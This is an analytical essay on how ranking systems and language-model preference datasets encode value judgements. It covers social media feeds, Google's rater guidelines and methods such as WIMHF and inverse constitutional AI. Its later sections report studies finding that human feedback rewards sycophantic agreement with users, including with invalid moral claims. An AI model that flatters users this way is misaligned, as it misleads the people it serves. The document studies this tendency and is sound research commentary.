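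Facebook cut the weight of an angry reaction to four likes in 2018 and to zero in September 2020, when it set "love" and "sad" at two. Merrill and Oremus report that, according to the company's data scientists, users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. This is good evidence that the old weight did harm by Facebook's own standards. A weight of zero is still a value judgement, because it discounts every angry reaction, whether to a provocation or to a report of police corruption that the user may be glad to have seen.

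### Google's instructions to quality raters

Google publishes the guidelines it gives to its search quality raters, who are hired through contractors and judge results in their own language and region. The September 2025 edition is more than 180 pages long and describes two main ratings. Page quality, rated from lowest to highest, reflects how well a page achieves its purpose and whether people can trust it. "Needs met", rated from "fails to meet" to "fully meets", reflects how useful a result is to someone who typed a particular query.

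The guidelines divide credibility into experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, and make trust the most important. A fraudster's page is untrustworthy even if the fraudster is an expert. The guidelines set higher standards for what Google calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, which could affect people's health, finances or safety, or the welfare of society. The lowest category includes pages that encourage hatred or violence against a group, or that could harm people by contradicting well-established expert consensus.

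Few people would object to most of this, but informed people disagree about some of the choices. Under the guidelines, raters should favour professional advice over personal testimony on medical treatment, but can accept testimony about living with an illness. They are asked to research a site's reputation, which tends to favour established institutions over newcomers and dissidents. They are also supposed to leave out their own political and religious views, which assumes that the instructions alone are enough to settle a rating.

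Rating pages by expert consensus works for some queries about abortion but not for others. If the query is about the side effects of an abortion drug, a rater can look up the medical evidence. For "is abortion wrong", no comparable consensus exists. A rater must decide whether a seminary, a clinic or a philosophy department has the relevant expertise, and in doing so comes close to answering the question. An auditor could test this by giving the same pages and guidelines to raters with different moral views. If they agree on the drug pages but diverge on the moral ones, their ratings of the moral pages depend on their own values, contrary to the assumption in the guidelines.

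Google says that no single rating changes where a page ranks. It uses the ratings to test proposed changes, for example by showing raters results with and without a change side by side. In that role the guidelines are more like a rubric for grading the search engine than a list of ranking weights. Ratings can still influence rankings in aggregate. Judge Amit Mehta's September 2025 opinion on remedies in the US antitrust case against Google describes a ranking model, RankEmbed, that learns from search logs and raters' scores. This is compatible with Google's statement, because a model can learn from thousands of ratings without any one of them changing the rank of the page it concerns. Through such a model, a contested judgement in the guidelines can affect the ranking of pages no rater has seen.

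### Twitter's feed and what users said they wanted

Outsiders can measure a feed without access to the company's code if users agree to share what they see. Separating the effect of the ranking from users' own choices is hard, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts however the feed is ordered. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by comparing two feeds for the same person.

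In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected, through their browsers, the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. They also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated the tweets from both feeds mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

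The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the chronological one in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings varied in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Effect of the engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility to the reader's or another political out-group | +0.24 SD |
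| Reader's feelings about their own out-group | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but engagement ranking did show them political tweets they did not want. Participants also reported more happiness from the ranked feed, as well as more anger, sadness and anxiety, which the researchers had not predicted. Labels by GPT-4 gave similar results for the properties of the tweets themselves, so the findings are less likely to depend on how readers interpreted an author's mood.

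Milli and colleagues next built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as in Twitter's feed. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility greatly reduced it without showing users more tweets from their own side.

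The study covers a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The third feed had only about twenty tweets to draw on, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. People might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if the pool had contained more of them.

### X's feed and the values of 715 users

In August 2026 several news outlets reported that X shows its users, especially Democrats, posts that make them angry. The reports were based on *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of 715 American users recruited in September and October 2024 with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant reported their values using Schwartz's list of 19 and installed a browser extension that collected their "For You" and "Following"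 feeds.

A language model trained on human labels estimated which values each post expressed. The researchers then ordered the values by how much each one increased the chance that a post from a followed account would appear in the ranked feed. They compared this order with each person's own ranking of the values using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

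| Compared with users' stated values | Overall | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values that the feed amplified | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values in posts that users liked | not given | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts that users reposted | not given | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts that users replied to | not given | −0.070 | 0.056 |

Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.302 and no difference between the parties, so the mismatch arose when the feed selected among those posts. The feed promoted posts that expressed conservation values, such as tradition and obedience to rules, and demoted posts about caring and concern for others. A second, preregistered study found the same gap between the parties but a slightly positive correlation of 0.037 for Republicans, so the finding for Democrats is more secure.

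Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the pattern. People like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. If the ranking gives replies up to 27 times the weight of likes, a few arguments could lead the system to show someone more posts they will argue with. This explanation fits the 2023 weights and the worked example above, but the direct evidence for it is thin. The engagement data with value labels consist of 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. If that share applies to the labelled actions, the correlations for replies depend on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues call for causal tests.

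A simpler mechanism could produce part of the result. If most people rank caring highly and the feed ranks posts about caring lower for all users, the average correlation will be negative even if the system has learned nothing about any individual's arguments. The data on replies would then matter little, and cutting the reply weight would help less than the researchers' account implies.

Some of the coverage does not match the paper. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news item from Stanford HAI, which part-funded the work, says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper found that they were less likely to like or repost it. The news item also describes the participants as randomly selected, but the researchers filled quotas.

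X did not respond to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), one of the first reports of the finding. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in a post on X that the finding "is no longer true" and that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a response. He said that in July X had given that predictor "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post", and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* notes that his post was not a formal response from the company.

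Bier's reply supports the researchers' suspicion about replies, since he says X knew that angry replies led people to more of the same. His claim about the remedy is harder to accept because he gave no data for it. The published code, as JOPR reads it, adds 15 to a base weight of 5, which multiplies the reply weight by 4, not 15. The change would push strangers' provocations down relative to friends' posts, but the third row of the earlier table suggests that it also rewards friends who start quarrels. Repeating the 2024 measurement on the current feed would be a better test than relying on either the code or the post.

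In a field experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) moved some X users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one. According to Nature Asia (2026), the switch led them to use the platform more and adopt more conservative policy priorities, and made them more likely to follow conservative activists. Moving users the other way had little effect. This complicates audits that use the accounts someone follows as a neutral baseline, because the algorithm may have influenced which accounts they follow.

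### Reranking feeds by stated values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tried to build an alternative feed that ranks posts by the values its user chooses. GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. The user gives each value a weight from −1 to 1, and a post's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the user's weight for that value. X's formula has the same form but uses predicted actions instead of expressed values. If a user sets tradition at 1, personal security at 0.25 and all other values at 0, a post that scores 2 on tradition and 4 on personal security gets 3 points.

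The model's labels are about as good as one person's. On 4,562 posts that at least four people had labelled, the model's average distance from the consensus was 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for an individual annotator. However, a score of 0 can mean either that a post is unrelated to a value or that it contradicts that value. A post about football and a post that mocks religious tradition would both score 0 for tradition.

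In the first experiment, 141 American users filled in a 57-question values survey. The researchers then reranked posts from each person's own feed by one of that person's most important values and showed the top twenty beside the top twenty in X's order. Participants correctly identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. About 37% were right in all four of their trials, compared with 6% expected from guessing. They identified the value-ranked feed every time when the value was preservation of nature and 89.7% of the time when it was caring. For avoiding upsetting other people, the figure was only 47.1%, so a user who ranks a feed by that value cannot easily tell whether the setting has had any effect.

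The second experiment, with 250 people, replaced the survey with sliders that participants could adjust while watching the feed change. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report on their project page that recognition fell from 72.6% with one active value to 61.5% with several. The order of the value-ranked feeds was almost unrelated to that of X's feed, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.06 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse).

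That figure is weaker evidence than it appears for the researchers' view that current algorithms do not reflect users' desired values. Sorting the same posts by length or at random would probably also give a tau near 0, so the figure shows that the two orders differ but not that the new one is better. Users may also recognise a feed without preferring it. Since all the posts came from the "For You" feed, the experiments could only rearrange what X had already selected.

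A longer list of values gives users finer control. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026) combined six existing lists into a library for a browser extension that reranks X. They started with 145 values, dropped those that nobody could judge from a single post, such as diversity of content, and merged those that tended to occur together, which left 78. In an experiment with 257 people, users could express what they wanted more precisely with the full library than with one list. But no method that scores posts separately can guarantee that a feed includes both sides of the abortion debate, for example, because that depends on the whole set of posts.

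### Whether stated preferences are a better standard than clicks

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, because people may give answers that make them look good or predict their own wishes badly. Clicks are also plentiful, while most users never answer a survey, so a platform that relied only on stated preferences would know very little about them.

However, the case for clicks assumes that people want more of whatever they act on, and replies are a clear counterexample. Even a voluntary click on something enjoyable may be a poor guide to what the person wants on reflection. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on people's actual preferences with recommendations based on their ideal preferences. People were more likely to choose the recommendations based on actual preferences and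 enjoyed them more. But they felt better off after those based on ideal preferences, thought their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service.

Questions about specific posts are a better standard for judging whether a feed serves its users than questions about general values. Milli and colleagues asked about particular tweets, whereas Epstein and colleagues asked about general values in life. A nurse who puts caring first may open X to read about football, and a feed without posts about caring would not be failing her. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues accept this point, so their second experiment let people set the feed directly. A mismatch between a feed and its users' general values is still a reason to ask them about specific posts.

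Companies can use both signals. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that many platforms already predict answers to surveys about individual posts and that using those predictions can improve retention. They also cite an experiment in which moving hostile political posts down the feed did not reduce likes or shares. Using more stated preferences may therefore cost companies little, although Milli and colleagues describe the evidence as far from conclusive.

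Stated preferences are the weakest standard for judging a feed when it affects people other than its user. Participants in the Twitter study wanted fewer attacks on their own side but accepted attacks on their opponents, so a feed that fully matched their preferences would keep the attacks on opponents. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built on users' values could become "value echo chambers". An auditor who objects to such a feed needs to rely on a normative principle, such as one about how citizens should treat each other, rather than on what its users want.

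## Finding what a preference dataset measures and what its annotators chose

A feed's designers write down how much a reply is worth, but nobody does this for a joke or a refusal in a preference dataset, so an auditor has to estimate their value from the labels. Movva and colleagues developed a method for this in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (WIMHF), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Unlike *Value Imprint*, WIMHF doesn't need a list of values.

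### Prompts, responses and labels

Let p be the prompt in a row of a preference dataset, r_A and r_B the two responses, and y the label, which is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if the annotator chose B. Movva and colleagues write the probability of a row as a product of three distributions, for prompts, responses and labels:

Pr(p) · Pr(r_A, r_B | p) · Pr(y | r_A, r_B, p)

The annotators' preferences appear only in the last term, and only for the responses that come from the second term. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes this in the language of causal inference. The prompt and the two responses are a treatment, the label is its outcome, and researchers observe outcomes only for the treatments that annotators received.

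A measurable preference is a way in which the two responses differ, and an expressed preference is a difference that predicts the label. Suppose again that every response about abortion declines to take a side. Then z, the difference between A and B in how far they take a side, is 0 in every pair. A regression multiplies z by a coefficient β, so the product is always 0, and a β of −5 fits the labels as well as a β of 5. To estimate β, the developer would have to generate responses that differ in this respect, since adding annotators would not help.

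A dataset can also measure a feature that its annotators show no preference for. In PRISM, 12% of pairs differ in whether a response presents both sides' arguments, but this changed the win rate by 0 percentage points. That result fits poorly with Movva and colleagues' conclusion that PRISM's annotators prefer responses with multiple viewpoints. Their evidence is a 9-point preference for neutral discussion of religion and another for a neutral tone, but an answer can have a neutral tone without presenting both sides. Holding length constant may also have hidden part of a preference for hearing both sides.

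### From two responses to a named feature

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. WIMHF uses an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers for each response, and subtracts one list from the other:

e_Δ = e_A − e_B

e_Δ contains information about how the responses differ, but no person could read it. The researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites e_Δ as a combination of a few features. Its encoder calculates 32 feature values and sets the weaker ones to 0, leaving about four active per pair. Its decoder approximates e_Δ from those four, and training reduces the error. Because each pair has so few active features, the error is lowest when each feature represents a difference that recurs across many pairs.

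A feature's value is positive when response A has more of the feature and negative when B does. If A gives a balanced answer on abortion and B refuses, a refusal feature might be −1.8, while a feature for bulleted lists might be +0.6 because A uses more of them. Swapping the responses would reverse both signs. Autoencoders of this type usually allow only positive values, but Movva and colleagues dropped that restriction because it produced duplicate features, one for a concept in A and another for the same concept in B.

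GPT-5 then names each feature. It receives five pairs from the top 5% of the feature's values and describes what separates the responses, repeating this five times with different samples. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, tests each description on 300 held-out pairs in which the feature is active. It marks a pair +1 if the description fits A better, −1 if it fits B better and 0 if it fits neither. The researchers correlate these marks with the feature's values, keep the best description, and discard the feature if the correlation is not statistically significant. On average, 19.6 of the 32 features pass. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal components, a standard way to summarise data, only 4.9 passed.

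The names are still rough, with an average correlation of 0.33. In LMArena, for example, the feature called "refuses user's request" is active in 16% of pairs, but a language model that searched for explicit refusals found them in only 8.8%. Many of the other pairs probably differ in something milder, such as hedging. Movva and colleagues therefore recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values before drawing conclusions from a name.

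The number of features is also a matter of judgement. Raising the number from 32 to 128 for Community Alignment increased the distinct features from 24 to 72, though a larger share were redundant. A short list is enough for an overview. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the predictable signal in six datasets. An auditor interested in one narrow subject, such as abortion, would do better to use more features or analyse only the relevant prompts.

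### From a feature to a change in win rate

The method has not used the labels up to this point. WIMHF now fits a logistic regression for each feature:

Pr(y = 1) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The variable z is the feature's value, α is a constant, and ℓ is the difference in word count, included to control for length.

The researchers rescale z to have a standard deviation of 1. Raising z by one standard deviation then multiplies the odds that A wins (the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing) by exp(β). The paper mistakenly has "log-odds" here. In Community Alignment, the feature for sustainability and eco-friendly options has an average coefficient of −0.28, so a one-standard-deviation increase multiplies the odds by exp(−0.28), or 0.76. If A's chance of winning was 50%, it would fall to 43%.

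Measuring the effect per standard deviation makes it look smaller than it is. The feature is 0 in 87% of pairs, so one standard deviation is small compared with the feature's value in a pair where sustainability comes up. Movva and colleagues also report a change in win rate. They leave out the pairs where z is 0, replace z with 1 if A has more of the feature and 0 if B does, and fit the regression again. The change in win rate is the average difference between the predicted chance that A wins when z is 1 and when z is 0, with the difference in length held fixed.

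For refusals in LMArena, the reported change is −31 points. With two responses of equal length, α = 0.64 and β = −1.28 would produce this figure. If B is the refusal, A wins with probability σ(0.64), or 65.5%. If A is the refusal, A wins with probability σ(0.64 − 1.28), or 34.5%. The −31 points are the difference between these two probabilities, not a fall from 50% to 19%, so a refusal still wins about one time in three.

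### What annotators chose in seven datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to LMArena, HH-RLHF, PRISM, Community Alignment and three other datasets. These were PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety; the preference data for the open model Tulu 3; and a set of Reddit comments, with upvotes in place of annotators' labels. They removed non-English text and questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so their results don't cover either. The table gives the findings most relevant to contested values.

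| Dataset | Feature of the response | Share of pairs | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | 16% | −31 points |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual roleplay or description | 9% | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | 9% | −14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request | 27% | −34 |
| Tulu 3 | Fulfils requests that violate content guidelines | 15% | +10 |
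| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | 10% | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | 11% | +14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | 10% | +9 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability and eco-friendly options | 13% | −34 |

Preferences for direct answers and structured formatting appear in most of the datasets. In Community Alignment, a direct and practical answer gains 36 points, while an answer written in prose instead of a list loses 48. Most other preferences are specific to one dataset.

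Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so the features do not match exactly across datasets. To compare the datasets directly, the researchers had GPT-5 mini mark 12 selected features in 10,000 random pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's users strongly preferred an informal tone, which was what PRISM's annotators disliked most. Responses that took a critical stance and stressed harms did well on Reddit and badly in Community Alignment.

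These conflicts don't prove that the groups hold different values, because they answered different questions. According to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), Anthropic collected HH-RLHF under two task conditions, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. LMArena's users vote on answers to their own prompts, and its pairs with the strongest refusal values mostly involve requests for sexual or disturbing fiction. The same person could reject a response that gives advice on committing a crime and still want a model to write a horror story.

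The sustainability result seems to reflect a dislike of answers that raised the topic when the user hadn't asked about it, rather than indifference to the environment. Indifference is less likely because 75% of Community Alignment's annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, the annotator preferred an answer about a classic black tuxedo to one that began by putting sustainability "at the forefront of fashion choices". When another asked how a beginner could build a website, the rejected answer opened with the environmental impact of web hosting. The model probably added the topic because it had been instructed to give responses with diverse values.

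At least one annotator welcomed mentions of sustainability when they were relevant. This person explained a choice among restaurant recommendations in Barcelona by praising the mention of locally sourced and sustainable ingredients. But a reward model trained on the whole dataset could learn to penalize sustainability in general, even in answers to questions about green travel. A developer who knows this can collect more pairs in which the topic is relevant.

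### Training on a mixture

Developers often combine several preference datasets to train one model. In LMArena's refusal pairs, the refusal wins 34.5% of the time, while the 14-point effect in HH-RLHF implies that it wins about 57% of the time there. If a developer mixes equal numbers of these pairs, a reward model that cannot distinguish the two sources will learn a win rate of about 46%, close to indifference. With four LMArena pairs for every one from HH-RLHF, it will learn 39%. The relative sizes of the datasets therefore act much like ranking weights in a feed, although the developer may have chosen them for convenience.

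A real reward model also takes the prompt as input. If one dataset contains requests for criminal advice and the other requests for fiction, the model can learn to favour refusals for the first and compliance for the second, and the conflict largely disappears. The risk is greatest when similar prompts have conflicting labels. Movva and colleagues warn that standard training does not represent such disagreements, so the preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways.

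Older comparisons of preference datasets would have missed the problem. For example, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* compares datasets by scale, label noise and information content, but two datasets could match on all three and still reward opposite behaviour.

### How far to trust the features

If the features describe what annotators cared about, they should predict the annotators' choices. Movva and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that response A won than to one that response B won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same choices.

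Results differ widely between datasets, which the average does not show. On LMArena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so the features account for nearly all of the predictable signal. On HH-RLHF, the features scored 0.587 and the reward model 0.789, so the list of features omits most of what predicts choices in that dataset and is not a full account of its values.

Another check used 5,000 pairs from Community Alignment whose annotators had explained their choices in writing. GPT-5 judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. This is good evidence that the method finds subjects people noticed, but weaker evidence about what they liked, because GPT-5 was instructed to ignore whether an explanation favoured a feature or its opposite. For example, an explanation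 that praised a discussion of AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI".

Three outside machine-learning researchers also rated 47 features that predicted choices. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful for understanding what people prefer. The raters judged whether the feature names were clear and useful, not whether they were correct, and the paper calls this exercise a basic "sniff test".

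The researchers repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with a different embedding model and found similar features. In one matched pair, though, the name of the feature found with OpenAI's embeddings described withholding instructions for a harmful or rude action, while the closest feature from the other model was a brief response without specific details. This difference should make an auditor cautious, because a reader would take the first for a moral preference and the second for a stylistic one.

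### Relabelling refusals in LMArena

WIMHF can also trace a preference to individual rows, which a developer can then change. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the LMArena pairs with the highest values for refusing unsafe requests. They then used the altered data to train a reward model based on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, and tested it on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models.

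With the original labels, the reward model's accuracy on the safety questions was 8.9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. After 1,000 swaps it was 46.2%, a gain of about 37 percentage points, which the paper reports as 37%. Accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error. A small number of labels can therefore have a large effect on safety scores, although the corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

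The swaps also affect the public chatbot rankings that LMArena calculates from the same votes. Its Elo ratings predict how often one model will beat another. After the researchers swapped the 1,000 labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A gain of that size raises a model's expected win rate against a previously equal opponent from 50% to about 66%. Of the 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. A model's rank therefore depends partly on whether a justified refusal counts as a loss.

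Movva and colleagues call the original votes "misaligned", which few people would dispute for some pairs but is contestable for others. One of the pairs with the strongest refusal values concerns a mock interview in which a plane-crash survivor hints that she ate the other passengers. One model wrote it as dark comedy and the other refused because of "implied harmful acts". Swapping that label records a preference for the refusal that the annotator did not have. A developer may have good reasons to overrule its annotators, but it should record which rows it changed and the principle it applied. Dropping a disputed pair is milder because it removes the vote without inventing the opposite one.

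### Correlation and cause

The regressions show which features are associated with winning, but, as Movva and colleagues acknowledge, they cannot show that those features caused the annotators' choices. The two responses in an LMArena pair usually come from different models, so the one that refuses may also be worse in other ways, and the main analysis controls only for length. The researchers did check whether users disliked responses without sexual content simply because many of them were refusals. The dislike persisted when they controlled for refusal and when they removed every pair with an explicit refusal.

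An experiment can separate causes by changing one feature at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this by having a language model rewrite a response to add more of one feature, such as jargon, while keeping others, such as length, roughly the same. The model then rewrites the result to remove the feature, so that both versions carry any side effects of rewriting, and people compare the two. An auditor could use this method to test the sustainability result by adding the same sentence about eco-friendly options to answers about formal wear and answers about green travel. If people mark down only the answers about formal wear, the annotators objected to irrelevance.

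In WIMHF's results for HH-RLHF, responses that express uncertainty or deflect the question lose 14 points. In an earlier experiment, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, generated outputs with different degrees of assertiveness and found that annotators preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted the annotators' judgement of errors. The experiment used other data, but it makes it more likely that a confident tone itself causes annotators to prefer a response.

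Movva and colleagues and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) both point out that a model can learn from a feature that merely accompanies good answers. A correlation between a feature and annotators' choices is therefore enough to warn a developer about what a reward model might pick up, but a claim that annotators value the feature needs an experiment.

Even when a feature causally affects annotators' choices, those choices may not reflect settled opinions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from answers people give only to complete the task, preferences they construct on the spot, and artefacts of the questionnaire. An auditor who can reach the annotators can show them some of the same pairs again after a delay. If their choices change at random, the labels contain little information about their values, even if some feature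 predicted the original choices well.

### Starting from a hypothesis

Before WIMHF, researchers usually began with a list of features they already suspected mattered. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to score responses on named features, fitted a logistic regression to the differences in scores, and used the coefficients to measure each feature's importance. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used a similar approach to test whether human feedback rewards answers that agree with the user.

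"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used Claude 2 to brainstorm features and chose 23, including truthfulness, friendliness, authoritativeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. GPT-4 compared the responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and marked each feature +1, 0 or −1. The researchers then fitted one Bayesian regression to all the features, assuming beforehand that each was equally likely to raise or lower a response's chance of being chosen. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

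All else being equal, annotators favoured the response that agreed more with the user's beliefs. This was consistently one of the most predictive features, though authoritativeness was more predictive in some versions of the analysis. Annotators also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

That figure is not directly comparable with WIMHF's. Sharma and colleagues measured how A's chance of being preferred changes between an even pair and one in which A has the feature, for example from 50% to 56%. WIMHF compares A having the feature with B having it, so the same effect would appear as 12 points, from 44% to 56%. Sharma and colleagues' regression also holds the other features constant, which tends to shrink each estimate.

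The high accuracy of the 2023 regression also needs some caution, because several of its questions, such as which response is more relevant or more informative, come close to asking GPT-4 which one is better. If the annotators agree with GPT-4 about quality, GPT-4's answers will predict the annotators' choices well without explaining them.

WIMHF did not find the sycophancy effect. None of the 24 features it named in HH-RLHF concerns agreement with the user's beliefs, probably because the method embeds only the responses. Whether "Yes, you're right" panders to the user depends on what the user said in the prompt. Movva and colleagues found that adding the prompt made little difference on average, but on HH-RLHF, combining prompt and response raised the AUC of the embeddings from 0.647 to 0.674. Testing a named hypothesis is therefore safer for any value that depends on how an answer relates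 to its question. But none of the 23 features from 2023 would have revealed the sustainability effect, because nobody had thought to ask about it.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested the sycophancy hypothesis again. Unlike the earlier work, it distinguished agreeing with a user who is right, which is not a fault, from agreeing with one who is wrong. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and rated each response from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). The model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one.

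| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| LMArena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gaps are modest, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that they weaken the simple account that human feedback teaches models to flatter. This is a reasonable reading of HH-RLHF, where the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and only 3.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. It fits LMArena less well, where the gap was 23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, compared with 14.2 for valid factual ones. LMArena users therefore favoured agreement most in a category where the model should have corrected them. In Community Alignment, the gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims was −2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also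 point out that rewarding agreement with valid claims could still teach a model to agree in general.

They recommend checking a dataset separately for each combination of validity and subject, then rebalancing it before training. For moral questions, the results depend heavily on who decides that a claim is invalid. Their scheme has a separate label for claims based on faith or values, which should cover "abortion is always wrong", and reserves "invalid" for claims that evidence refutes. An auditor who borrows the scheme should read a sample of the moral claims that the grader marked invalid, because a grader that confuses the two labels would count agreement with one side of a moral dispute as sycophancy.

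## Restating preferences as written rules

WIMHF gives an auditor a list of features and a change in win rate for each. Other methods write preferences as instructions, such as "choose the response that gives the arguments on both sides". An annotator or a member of the public can read an instruction and object that it is a bad rule or that it isn't what they meant. A language model generates instructions that might explain people's choices, and researchers then check how well the instructions reproduce those choices.

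### From labelled pairs to a list of rules

In constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges responses by a written list of principles called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, presented at ICLR in 2025, reverse the process by starting from the judgements and looking for the constitution. Given the original labels p_o, they want the list c of at most n principles that maximises

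agreement(p_o, p_M(c))

Here p_M(c) stands for the labels that a language model M gives when it follows c, and agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of labels match. Nobody can try every possible list, so the algorithm (ICAI) approximates the best one in five steps:

1. A language model reads a pair with its label and proposes several principles that could explain the choice. It does this for every pair.
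2. A clustering algorithm groups principles that have similar embeddings.
3. The algorithm keeps one principle at random from each group, which removes most duplicates.
4. An LLM judge applies each remaining principle to every pair and answers that it favours the first response, favours the second or is not relevant.
5. The algorithm discards principles that don't help to reproduce the labels or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct answers minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

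For the abortion pair in which the annotator chose a balanced answer over a refusal, the model might generate the rules "choose the response with both sides", "choose the longer response" and "choose the response that doesn't refuse". All three fit that pair, so Step 4 can distinguish between them only if the dataset has other pairs in which, for example, the balanced response is shorter.

The 10% threshold removes rules about rare subjects. If 3% of a dataset's prompts concern abortion, no rule specific to abortion can meet the threshold, however well it predicts the labels. An auditor interested in one subject would need to lower the threshold or run the algorithm only on prompts about that subject.

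### Four tests of the method

Findeis and colleagues first tried to recover rules they already knew. They made three sets of 30 pairs, basing each set on three rules. The first set used rules that neither people nor models should strongly favour or oppose, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The second favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed those labels. With the recovered constitutions, GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced the labels in the first and third sets more accurately than when simply asked for the best response. On the second set, it had little room to improve. The recovered rules often matched the originals closely, but the test was easier than a real audit because the researchers had built each pair around a single rule.

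The next test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each labelled by four people. GPT-4o already agreed with most of these labels, and a constitution made little difference. The researchers therefore reversed every label, derived a constitution from half of the pairs and tested it on the other half. GPT-4o agreed with 61% of the reversed labels when given the constitution and 34% without it.

This shows that written rules can steer GPT-4o against its usual preferences. But reversing the verdicts of a judge that agrees with 34% of the reversed labels would raise its agreement to 66%, five points more than the constitution achieved. The result therefore doesn't show that the rules captured anything more specific than "choose the worse response".

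For LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, the researchers wrote a three-rule constitution for each of two users, who had labelled 9 and 12 pairs. Each constitution helped GPT-4o reproduce the choices of the user it was written for, but it transferred poorly to the other user. The researchers had too few labels to set any aside for testing, and three rules could fit a dozen choices partly by luck.

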